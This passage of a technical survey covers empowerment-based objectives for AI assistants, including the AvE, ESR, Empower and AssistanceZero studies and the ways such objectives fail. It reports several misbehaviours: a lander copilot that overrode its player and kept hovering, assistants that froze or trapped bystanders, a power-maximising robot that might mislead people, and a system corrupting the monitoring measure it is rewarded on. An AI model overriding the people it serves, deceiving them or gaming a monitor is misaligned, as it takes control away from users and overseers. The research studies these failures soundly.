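The test world could be the building with four rooms and a hub, plus a dial room whose door also locks behind the agent. The dial has 16 settings, all visible to the agent and none relevant to any task. The dial room therefore has 4 bits of one-step empowerment, compared with 2 bits for the hub.

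Two groups of agents would use the same learning algorithm and receive the same task rewards. One group would see its task before the first move, while the other would see a blank instruction until after that move. The experimenters would then give both groups a blank instruction, let them move once, and, before revealing the task, calculate the potential empowerment of the state each agent had reached. For comparison, a third group would receive empowerment as its reward.

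| Training | Expected first move with a blank instruction | Empowerment over the rooms | Empowerment over everything the agent perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task shown before the first move | No consistent preference | Varies | Varies |
| Task shown after the first move | Hub | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Reward for empowerment | Dial room | 0 bits | 4 bits |

Without the dial room, the experimenters could not distinguish agents that prepare for their training tasks from agents that seek empowerment in general, because both would go to the hub. A blank instruction would also be unfamiliar to the first group. The experimenters could include some blank episodes without rewards in that group's training, so that the agents got used to the blank without learning any particular response to it.

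The agents would also need to be tested in new buildings, where the hub is behind a different door or opens onto a different number of rooms. An agent with a fixed habit would keep using the door from training, while one that responded to its options would find the hub in its new place and prefer a hub with more rooms. If the previous section is right about the conditions for selection, unlocking the doors or making one room correct 95% of the time should weaken the preference.

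A similar test could give language-model agents a mix of tasks on the shop-administration site, only some of which require logging in. One group would receive its instructions at the start of each training episode and the other after ten actions. Experimenters would then withhold the instructions from both groups and record how often the agents logged in anyway. They would also need to take this measurement before training, because a language model may already have learned from human text that logging in is useful. If both groups logged in more often after training, they would probably have picked up the habit from the tasks. An increase only in the group with late instructions would be evidence that learning the goal late had taught the agents to gain access in advance.

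## Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

So far, the objective has usually been the empowerment of the agent that lacks a goal. An assistant usually helps a person who has a goal, but the assistant does not know what it is. It can infer the goal and act on it, or it can raise the person's empowerment and let the person pursue the goal. In the second approach, empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to later states, and the assistant gets no reward for its own control.

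The usual model for inferring goals is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2016. A person and an assistant act in the same world and share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The assistant treats the person's actions as evidence of what earns the reward and plans accordingly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that this model assumes the person has a true utility function and the assistant can identify it. But people may not know their own goals, may change their minds, or may act in ways the assistant misreads.

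### Opening doors and moving blocks

In *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested the empowerment approach with real users, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They illustrate it with a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that infers the wrong goal might open only door B, which leaves the person stuck. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens B and C. If the person can also stay put, one open door gives 1 bit of empowerment and two give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Opening A or D would add nothing, because the person does not fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C.

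The assistant learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward

R(s) = R₀(s) + c × E_person(s)

Here R₀ covers anything that does not depend on the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_person is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and the coefficient c sets its weight.

Du and colleagues also imagine a hallway full of heavy objects, where a robot could either clear a path or carry the person. They say a robot using their method would clear the path. But under their formula, clearing the path scores higher only if the robot would otherwise decide where to carry the person. If the robot carries the person wherever they ask, the person has as much empowerment as in a clear hallway.

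The first experiment simulated a person on a grid, hemmed in by blocks that the person could not move. The person always headed straight for a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. It estimated the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. A baseline assistant instead kept a list of candidate goals and updated their probabilities each time the person moved. Each assistant had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The step counts below cover only successful trials.

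| Assistant | Person trapped in the centre | Person trapped in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100%, 2.57 steps | 100%, 4.35 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, with the true one missing | 55%, 3.30 steps | 92%, 4.51 steps |
| Infers the goal with every cell as a candidate | 50%, 2.27 steps | 90%, 4.35 steps |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100%, 4.80 steps | 100%, 5.24 steps |
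| Knows the goal | 100%, 1.91 steps | 100%, 4.10 steps |

When the list of possible goals was short and correct, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and needed fewer steps, because an assistant that knows where the person is going can clear that route first. When the list was long or wrong, the goal-inference assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new movements to learn from, and the trial never ended. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block away, because the block restricted the person.

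These failures depend partly on how the goal-inference method was designed. A person who stops beside a block gives good evidence that the goal is underneath it, and a better inference method could use that evidence. In the corner, where only two blocks trapped the person, goal inference rarely failed even with a poor list.

### A copilot that would not land

The user study used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot program shared control of the lander with the player. It received a reward for landing in the right place but was not given the flags' location, so it had to rely on the lander's motion and the player's last 20 inputs. Du and colleagues compared copilots with and without an added empowerment bonus.

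Computing empowerment for every state would have been too slow for a copilot that learned while people played, so Du and colleagues simulated 10 random trajectories from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions as a substitute. Under the Gaussian formula for capacity, a larger variance means more empowerment as long as the noise is the same everywhere. Otherwise the variance can be misleading, because a gust of wind that scattered the lander at random would also raise it.

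Variance also depends on how far apart the outcomes are, which empowerment ignores. Suppose an agent can reach only the two ends of a line from −1 to 1. If both are equally likely, the variance is 1 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If it can instead reach nine evenly spaced points, again equally likely, the variance falls to 0.42 but the empowerment rises to 3.17 bits. The results are therefore evidence about a rough proxy for empowerment rather than empowerment itself.

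Twenty people each practised for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the plain copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 times. A copilot was helping in both conditions, so the 17% doesn't measure how well people fly alone.

Tests with simulated pilots suggest where the bonus helped. With a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time, the landing rate rose from 8.5% with the plain copilot to 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. With a pilot that tended to repeat its previous action, both copilots succeeded in about 38% of rounds, compared with 12% for that pilot alone. With the bonus, the copilot learned to slow and steady the lander without being told to.

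When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing the lander from landing at all. They describe this as too much emphasis on stability. The objective rewards hovering because a hovering lander can still come down in many places, whereas landing, which the player wanted, gives up those options. The weight that worked best in the simulated tests was 0.001, out of a range from 0.00001 to 10.

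The variance measures what the lander could do, regardless of who gives the commands, so a copilot can ignore the player and still keep its bonus. The player's own empowerment would then fall, because their inputs would no longer affect the outcome. The survey is consistent with this concern. Participants agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control over the lander higher (4.7 compared with 3.6 out of 7), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Some said that the extra stability came with less control over the side thrusters.

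### Helpers that maximise choice

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to maximise the choice of another agent, the leader. They measured choice as the number of states the leader could reach, the entropy of its later state, or the entropy of its next action. A helper can learn these quantities by watching the leader, whereas Du and colleagues' assistant needs a simulator. But entropy counts random outcomes as choice, so it matches empowerment only if the world is deterministic and the leader's usual behaviour already makes the best use of its options.

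In one test, a helper had to stand on a switch to keep a door open for the leader. It learned to do so if it looked far enough ahead. In another, the leader wanted an apple in a dead end. Some helpers that didn't look far ahead blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers little choice. Helpers that looked further ahead and gave later choice more weight kept out of the way.

In a game of tag, three helpers trained to increase the leader's choice learned to shield it from its pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because the measure of choice gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changed mainly when the pursuers caught it.

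### Learning from the person's own behaviour

Random trajectories are a poor guide in larger worlds, where most random behaviour leads nowhere useful. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore maximise the person's effective empowerment:

average of Σ over t of γᵗ I(Aₜ; S₊ | sₜ)

Here Aₜ is the person's action at time t, and S₊ is again a later state. Myers and colleagues use effective rather than potential empowerment because the assistant sees only what the person actually does. They also consider this restriction useful because it directs help towards the states the person tends to seek, rather than every state someone could reach.

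Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates this with the same kind of paired scores that Song and colleagues later used for language-model agents. Neural networks learn both scores by contrastive training. Both scores use the assistant's action, but only one also uses the person's, so their difference measures how much the person's action helps predict a later state. The assistant receives this difference as its reward.

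For example, suppose a person tries to go left or right with equal probability. If boxes block both ways, the person stays put either way, so knowing the action does not help to predict the later state and the reward is zero. If the assistant clears both ways, knowing the action raises the probability of the person's destination from 1/2 to 1, so the reward is 1 bit. The assistant does not need to know which destination the person prefers.

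Effective empowerment is zero when a person's behaviour is completely predictable, so the measure relies on variation in what people do, for example because different users want different things.

### The link to reward

Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward under certain assumptions. The person chooses better actions with higher probability, to a degree set by a constant β. The possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states, and the person can eventually reach every state. If the horizon is long enough, then

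√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where e ≈ 2.718. The evenly spread rewards resemble the reward prior in Ji and colleagues' theorem, and they are just as unrealistic for a person who cares about a few outcomes.

The proof also depends on the fact that mutual information includes correlations that don't come from control. Over a long enough horizon, the direct effects of a single action fade, but the action still carries information about the future because both depend on what the person wants. For example, a person's first step towards the kitchen is a good sign that they will be there an hour later, even if that step didn't affect where they ended up. Channel capacity would not count this correlation, because it is calculated as if someone set the actions freely. At long horizons, a high score may therefore mean that the person's actions reveal their goal, rather than that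 the person controls the outcome.

### Results in a kitchen

On a grid like the one Du and colleagues used, ESR learned more slowly than AvE with two blocks but eventually did as well. With 5, 7 or 10 blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tested ESR in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. The simulated cook was a program trained to imitate people. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

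| Kitchen | ESR | Assistant that infers the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one episode, the ESR assistant followed the cook's lead. It waited until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

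ESR had the highest reward in every kitchen, but this is weak evidence about goal inference in general. The assistant that inferred the reward did about as well as random behaviour in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so a better version might have competed more closely with ESR. Myers and colleagues did not test ESR with real people. ESR needs to observe the person's actions, and it learns by trial and error alongside them, which could annoy a real user. It also assumes that only one person matters, although *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) warns that such help can reduce a bystander's control.

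### Writing the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied effective empowerment to language models that help people write code. Existing assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

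The training data are finished programs, with no ratings or record of which suggestions people accepted. The method picks a random point in a program and takes the text that follows. A language model calculates how likely that text is, given only the code before it. The method then keeps the longest continuation for which

−log₂ (probability of the continuation) < η

and trains the assistant to write exactly that much. The threshold η is a number of bits. With η = 0.32, the whole continuation has to have a probability above 2^(−0.32), or about 80%.

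Suppose a programmer has typed "for i" and the finished program continues with "in range(n". The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Next piece of text | Its probability | Probability of the continuation so far | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| range | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| ( | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| n | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.12 |

The assistant learns to write "in range(" and leave the number of repetitions to the programmer.

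### Why predictability stands in for empowerment

The argument starts from the effective empowerment of the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word that the person writes. If X is this token and F is the future text, then

I(X; F | text so far) = H(X | text so far) − H(X | F, text so far) ≤ H(X | text so far)

A token that anyone could have predicted conveys almost no information about the finished program. If the assistant writes such tokens, the person's keystrokes go into the choices that shape the program, so each keystroke decides more of it. The set of programs the person could write stays the same, because someone with a keyboard can type any program without help.

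Nobody knows the entropy of a programmer's next token, so Empower estimates it roughly, using the language model's surprisal for the token that the person actually wrote. Suppose nine programmers in ten sort a list in ascending order and one in ten in descending order. The entropy of this choice is 0.47 bits, which is above the threshold of 0.32. But if the program in the training data sorts in ascending order, the surprisal is only 0.15 bits, so the method treats the choice as routine and trains the assistant to make it. Programmers who want descending order then have to correct the suggestion.

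Entropy also does not measure whether a choice matters. If the finished program contains the token, the future text determines it, so H(X | F, text so far) is zero and even an arbitrary choice counts for its full entropy. Choosing between two names for a variable can then score as highly as choosing between two algorithms. This error makes the assistant stop too often, which is less harmful than making decisions for the person.

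Empower also never measures whether its suggestions increase the person's later control. It follows a fixed rule about where to stop, and relies on the argument above to connect this rule to empowerment. ESR, by contrast, learns which of the assistant's actions lead to states where the person has more influence.

### Tests with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 competition programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. A larger language model played the programmer. In each round it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion, then wrote up to 10 tokens itself. The assistants did not see the problem. The trained assistants had learned from solutions to 4,138 other problems, written by the same model that played the programmer. The main baselines were either trained to reproduce the next 10 or 20 tokens of these solutions or given no extra training.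 The table gives the share of problems solved, with η = 0.32 for Empower.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Trained to copy 20 tokens | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
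| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in all six pairings, although in one its lead over the best rival was within the margin of error. The abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned rival, but only one pairing in the table has an improvement that large (28.2% compared with 9.7%). The average over the six pairings is about 107%.

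Short suggestions were not enough to explain the result. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, it accepted suggestions from an untrained assistant with a 10-token limit more often than Empower's, but solved fewer problems. Ellis and colleagues also used a score that reduces the value of a correct program according to the effort it took:

score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

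A correct program scores 0.93 if the programmer had to read 200 suggested tokens and write 100, and a wrong program scores 0. Empower also scored highest on this measure in every pairing.

The comparison doesn't include simulated programmers working alone, so it is unclear whether Empower made the programmers more successful or just hindered them less than the alternatives did.

### Tests with people

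Eighteen people then worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes on it without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was Empower, and the other was the same model without extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
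| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. Seventeen of the 18 participants also said they had to delete less of Empower's work. The study is good evidence that people liked this assistant better than an untrained one. It is weaker evidence that empowerment was the reason, because Empower interrupted less often and wrote about half as much each time, and people might also have been pleased by a simpler method that made the other assistant write less. The published results also do not show whether participants solved more of the problem.

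The version that people used also had a much looser threshold than the one in the simulations. Ellis and colleagues set η to 4 after a pilot study, so a suggestion needed a probability of only 1 in 16. The assistant could therefore make three decisions with even odds, and in the example above it would have gone on to write "n". People may want an assistant that makes some of the smaller decisions for them, which a strict reading of the theory would not support.

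The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* in 2026. The conference version describes the same approach and emphasises that the method needs only text written by people. All the published experiments used programming problems, so it is still unclear how well the method would work for essays or for agents that act on a person's behalf.

Developers usually train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will rate highly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested one on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, for example by asking the chatbot to make a value judgement for the user. The preference model sometimes favoured a disempowering reply over a better one. The paper suggests that such models may capture people's satisfaction in the moment rather than longer-term effects, and recommends building empowerment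 into them. This is a looser idea of empowerment than channel capacity, and no existing method computes it for an open-ended conversation.

### Keeping track of possible goals

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that goal inference can work with far more possible goals than in Du and colleagues' grid, where having many goals made it look unreliable. The assistant helps a person build a house in a world based on Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan of the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, but real houses have regular features, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest.

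AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A planner then simulates possible sequences of actions and averages their rewards over these predictions. Each correct change to the building earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Leaving aside later effects, placing a block that has a probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it is worthwhile when p is above 50%. The assistant can act on a good guess and correct it afterwards. In one case it built the walls too high, saw the person remove a block, and removed the other extra blocks itself.

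Laidlaw and colleagues also built an assistant that works much like code completion. It learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan, and it acted only when it was confident in a prediction. They compared both assistants, and a third trained to imitate a human helper, by pairing each with a simulated builder.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
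|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Acts when confident | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The confident assistant follows nearly the same rule as Empower, yet it was almost useless here. One likely reason is that many stretches of code are easy to predict, while an assistant building a house may not be nearly certain even of a block that is probably right. The studies also used different baselines, since Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistants with no assistant, which Ellis and colleagues did not do in their simulations.

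Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. These results are stronger evidence of practical help than any of the empowerment studies provides. But AssistanceZero needs a collection of typical houses, a reward that measures progress towards a given plan, and a realistic model of how people build, while Empower needs only finished text.

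An assistant that keeps track of possible goals can also ask about them. Ellis and colleagues object that questions interrupt people. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) addresses this by including the user's effort in an assistance game for language models, with penalties for reading a question, answering it and receiving the wrong help. Suppose the penalty is 1 for the wrong help and 0.2 for a question. If two intentions are equally likely, guessing has an expected penalty of 0.5, so the assistant should ask. If the assistant is 90% sure of the intention, the expected penalty for guessing falls to 0.1, so it should help without asking.

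Asking questions does not always reveal the goal. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people played the assistant and questioned a simulated shopper for up to 15 turns about a product it wanted. They then ranked 15 candidate items, and their first choice was right 48% of the time, compared with the 7% expected from guessing. An assistant that bought the first choice would still have bought the wrong item more than half the time.

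Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. An assistant that plans well under uncertainty already has some reason to protect a person's options, because a cell it blocks might be the goal. But it protects options only for the goals it considers possible. If the true goal is not among them, an empowerment term could give the assistant a reason to keep other routes open.

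## How assistance by empowerment fails

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment never has to guess what the person wants, and most of its failures come from this. It may give the person control over things they don't care about, reduce other people's control, or keep options open that the person is trying to close. Most proposed repairs add some information about people's goals to the objective.

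### Control over things that do not matter

An agent that seeks its own empowerment can get stuck at a useless dial, and an assistant can make the same mistake when it chooses what a person will control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how large this mistake can be by comparing empowerment with two quantities that do refer to goals. Attainment is the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. Goal revelation is the information that events carry about which goal the person was pursuing. If G is a goal drawn at random from N candidates and ξ is the sequence of states that follows, revelation is I(G; ξ | s), which cannot exceed log₂ N. These quantities form a chain:

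B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

Here B(s) is a lower limit calculated from attainment, I(A → ξ | s) is the directed information from the person's actual actions to the states that follow, and E(s) is closed-loop empowerment over the whole path.

For the first inequality, suppose an observer guesses that whatever the person achieved was their goal. If people usually achieve their goals, the guess is usually right, so events must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum amount of information for the observer's error rate. With two goals and a 90% success rate, the minimum is 0.53 bits. The next inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so events cannot carry more information about the goal than the actions do. The last holds because the maximum in E(s) is taken over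 behaviours that include the person's actual behaviour. The calculation of B(s) also assumes that all goals are equally likely and that no sequence of events fulfils two goals.

High attainment therefore guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee any attainment. The proof uses a person in a hub with four rooms, any of which might be their goal. The hub also has a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. The person has three steps, and the assistant can make either the doors or the board work.

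| | Board works, doors locked | Doors work, board dead |
|---|---|---|
| Different paths the person can produce | 8³ = 512 | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Attainment of each goal | 0 | 1 |

With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each of three steps, which gives 512 possible paths. With the doors, they can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps or never enter one, which gives 13. An assistant that maximises empowerment will therefore lock the doors. The result is the same under the 2005 definition, which counts only final states and gives 6 bits for the board and 2.32 for the doors. Adding switches widens the gap without limit.

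Effective empowerment gives a better result in this example, as long as the person keeps trying the doors. The score is 2 bits if the doors work and zero if they are locked, because the attempts then have no effect. But a person who cannot get into any room might start playing with the switches, and random play would earn the assistant the full 9 bits. As with the dial, the designer would have to know in advance to exclude the board.

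### An interface that reveals every goal and grants none

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that maximising goal revelation can also fail, even though it ranks the doors above the board. Suppose a remote control has one button that turns on the heating and another that opens a window. Each works 90% of the time, and a failure looks the same whichever button the person pressed. Someone who watches the room learns 0.9 bits about what the person wanted.

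If an assistant swaps the wires, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, because each outcome still corresponds to one goal. But a person who wants heating now gets an open window or nothing. Attainment falls from 0.9 to zero for both goals. Empowerment doesn't change, because the two buttons still produce distinguishable outcomes with the same reliability.

A person who noticed the swap would press the other button, so the result concerns people who go on using the interface as labelled. Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan described a similar problem in 2022, that shuffling the keys of an interface does not change how much information each command carries about the next state. They proposed an additional reward for commands that depend consistently on the situation, assuming that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. The swap reduces attainment directly, so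 using attainment does not require this assumption.

These two cases are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, revelation 0.50 bits and the lower limit B(s) 0.27 bits.

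The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest revelation in 57.8% of the environments. The researchers compare this to a coin flip, but two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also small. On average, the state with the highest revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of the others. However, the simulation left out both causes of failure described above, since every outcome was a possible goal and no interface was scrambled. Even so, the measures agreed less often as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

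The same researchers suggest a way to monitor an assistant that people already use. Let P be the share of interactions in which people achieve what they were trying to do, and let q be the share in which they would have achieved it by chance. Then

revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

With ten possible goals, a chance rate of 10% and a success rate of 80%, revelation is at least 1.97 bits. If the success rate drops to 50%, this lower limit falls to 0.74 bits, which could warn operators that people are losing influence. But the limit also rises when people succeed less often than chance, as they would with swapped wires, so operators also have to check the success rate and know what each person was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the limit only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for its own measurement would learn to corrupt it.

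### Harm to bystanders

An assistant can help the person it serves and still harm others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025, revised 2026), Claire Yang and colleagues studied bystanders, people affected by an assistant that serves someone else. They give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Its objective gives it no reason to leave any rooms for the rest of the team, so it can obstruct them without intending to.

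Their measure compares two assistants in the same surroundings:

disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode. If J is lower with the trained assistant than with the reference assistant, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The reference assistant in the experiments acted at random.

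The paper's theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment but lower the bystander's. Suppose that, after discounting, the trained assistant takes five more such actions than the reference assistant, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.4 bits. Together, these extra actions lower it by at least 2 bits. If everything else the assistant does raises it by at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits overall. The theorem does little more than add up these gains and losses, and it does not predict how often assistants will choose trade-off actions. But it shows that the harm depends on the assistant's actions as well as on the surroundings.

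To measure how often such harm occurs, Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of a 5 by 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another was trained to help the user reach their goal. The researchers call the second objective goal inference, but according to their appendix this assistant was given the goal directly, so its results do not reflect mistakes in inferring it. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts.

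| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost control: empowerment | Bystander lost control: goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. The percentages count any loss, however small, so if an assistant's effect on bystanders were as likely to be good as bad, about half the layouts would show a loss. Rates between 43% and 61% are weak evidence of a general tendency to harm bystanders, while the 96% rate is strong evidence. The lowest rates suggest that an empowerment-maximising assistant with more abilities usually left bystanders at least as well off as a random one did.

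The worst layouts show how the losses happened. An assistant that could not pull boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another used boxes to make a narrow passage and then stood in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner because letting them out would not have helped the user.

The objectives differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander, stopping it for three steps at a time. The assistant that pursued the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant calculated its reward from simulated three-step futures in which the bystander always moved at random. Its reward therefore already accounted for the bystander's wandering, which the researchers say gave it less reason to freeze the bystander.

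This explanation is a hypothesis and may be incomplete. Unpredictable neighbours add noise to a person's channel, so freezing a bystander close to the user could still raise the user's empowerment. The result also depends on a crude model of other people. An assistant that predicted bystanders accurately might learn when stopping them would help.

An obvious fix is joint empowerment, where the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 layouts, separate from the 400, in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. The ordinary empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of these 106, joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

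Joint empowerment requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, and someone has to decide how much each person counts. Maximizing a plain sum of their empowerment also permits large sacrifices by one person. Suppose a user and a bystander can have 3 bits of empowerment each, or the user can have 7 and the bystander none. The assistant will choose the second option because its sum is higher, leaving the bystander with no choice.

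### Options a person wants to close

Salge and colleagues wrote that keeping one's options open is preferable "everything else being equal". When a person wants to commit to something, everything else is not equal, and an assistant that keeps their options open gets in the way. This is why Du and colleagues' copilot hovered instead of landing when they gave it too large an empowerment bonus.

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment has no reason to help her make a promise. Suppose Maria has eight ways to spend Saturday, or 3 bits of empowerment over the day, and asks her assistant to promise a friend that she will help him move house. If she can still break the promise, making it doesn't change her empowerment, so the assistant has no reason either to send the message or to withhold it. If she also asks it to cancel her other plans so that she can't back out, doing so would reduce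 her empowerment to zero, so the assistant will avoid doing what she asked.

Defenders of the objective can propose a longer horizon, but this would help only with commitments that eventually give the person more options. For example, a student who enrols in medical school gives up other courses but may have more careers to choose from later, so an assistant that looks far enough ahead would help the student enrol. Maria has good reason to make her promise even though it will not give her more options.

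Her friend does gain, because he can plan his move around her help. An objective that also counted his control might therefore favour the promise. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use the same effect to give a robot a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons correctly. Their robot models people as expecting the worst action that it has not ruled out. When it rules out bad actions, people can rely on it and achieve more. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, and do not present it as a realistic account of what people expect.

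An assistant that maximizes empowerment will also keep dangerous options available. Suppose a person recovering from an addiction can do 16 different things each day besides taking the drug, and asks the assistant to lock the drug away. With the drug locked away, the person has 4 bits of empowerment. With it available, there are 17 options, or 4.09 bits, so the assistant will not lock it away. Channel capacity is calculated as if people make the best possible use of their options, so an extra option can never lower it, however long the horizon.

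It would do better with a model of what the person will really do. Suppose a relapse would leave them with no empowerment. If the chance of a relapse is p, unlocking the cupboard gives them an average of (1 − p) × 4.09 bits the next day, which is less than 4 bits when p is above about 2%. The threshold is lower if a relapse lasts more than a day. An assistant that used this calculation would lock the cupboard.

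The same calculation could make the assistant paternalistic. Giving away savings also reduces a person's later options, and an assistant that only counts options cannot tell a considered gift from a mistake. An assistant that infers goals can use a request as good evidence of what the person wants, but one that maximises empowerment has no reason to treat a request to lock the cupboard differently from a request to open it.

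### Changing what a person believes

An assistant can also change how a person uses their options without changing the options themselves. *Who's in Charge?* describes someone who wants to comment on a public plan affecting a forest with endangered species. If an assistant convinces them that the area is degraded scrubland, they can still submit any comment they like, so their empowerment is unchanged. The paper still counts this as disempowerment because its definition covers distorted beliefs and value judgements that are not the person's own. Under the same definition, losing a skill through relying on a useful tool is not necessarily disempowering.

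Channel capacity cannot capture this kind of harm, since it does not depend on what the person believes or is likely to do. A measure that included people's beliefs could capture it, but could also reward deception. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham note that a robot maximising people's power might mislead them about one another's behaviour. For example, if two neighbours would each cooperate only when they expected the other to, a robot could help both by telling each that the other had already agreed. They suggest penalising differences between what people believe about one another and what the robot predicts.

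### A measure built on attainment

Heitzig and Potham's main proposal is to replace channel capacity with a measure of how many goals a person could attain. They represent a goal g as a set of states, and define the person's attainment of g as

C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise γ × average of C(s′, g)

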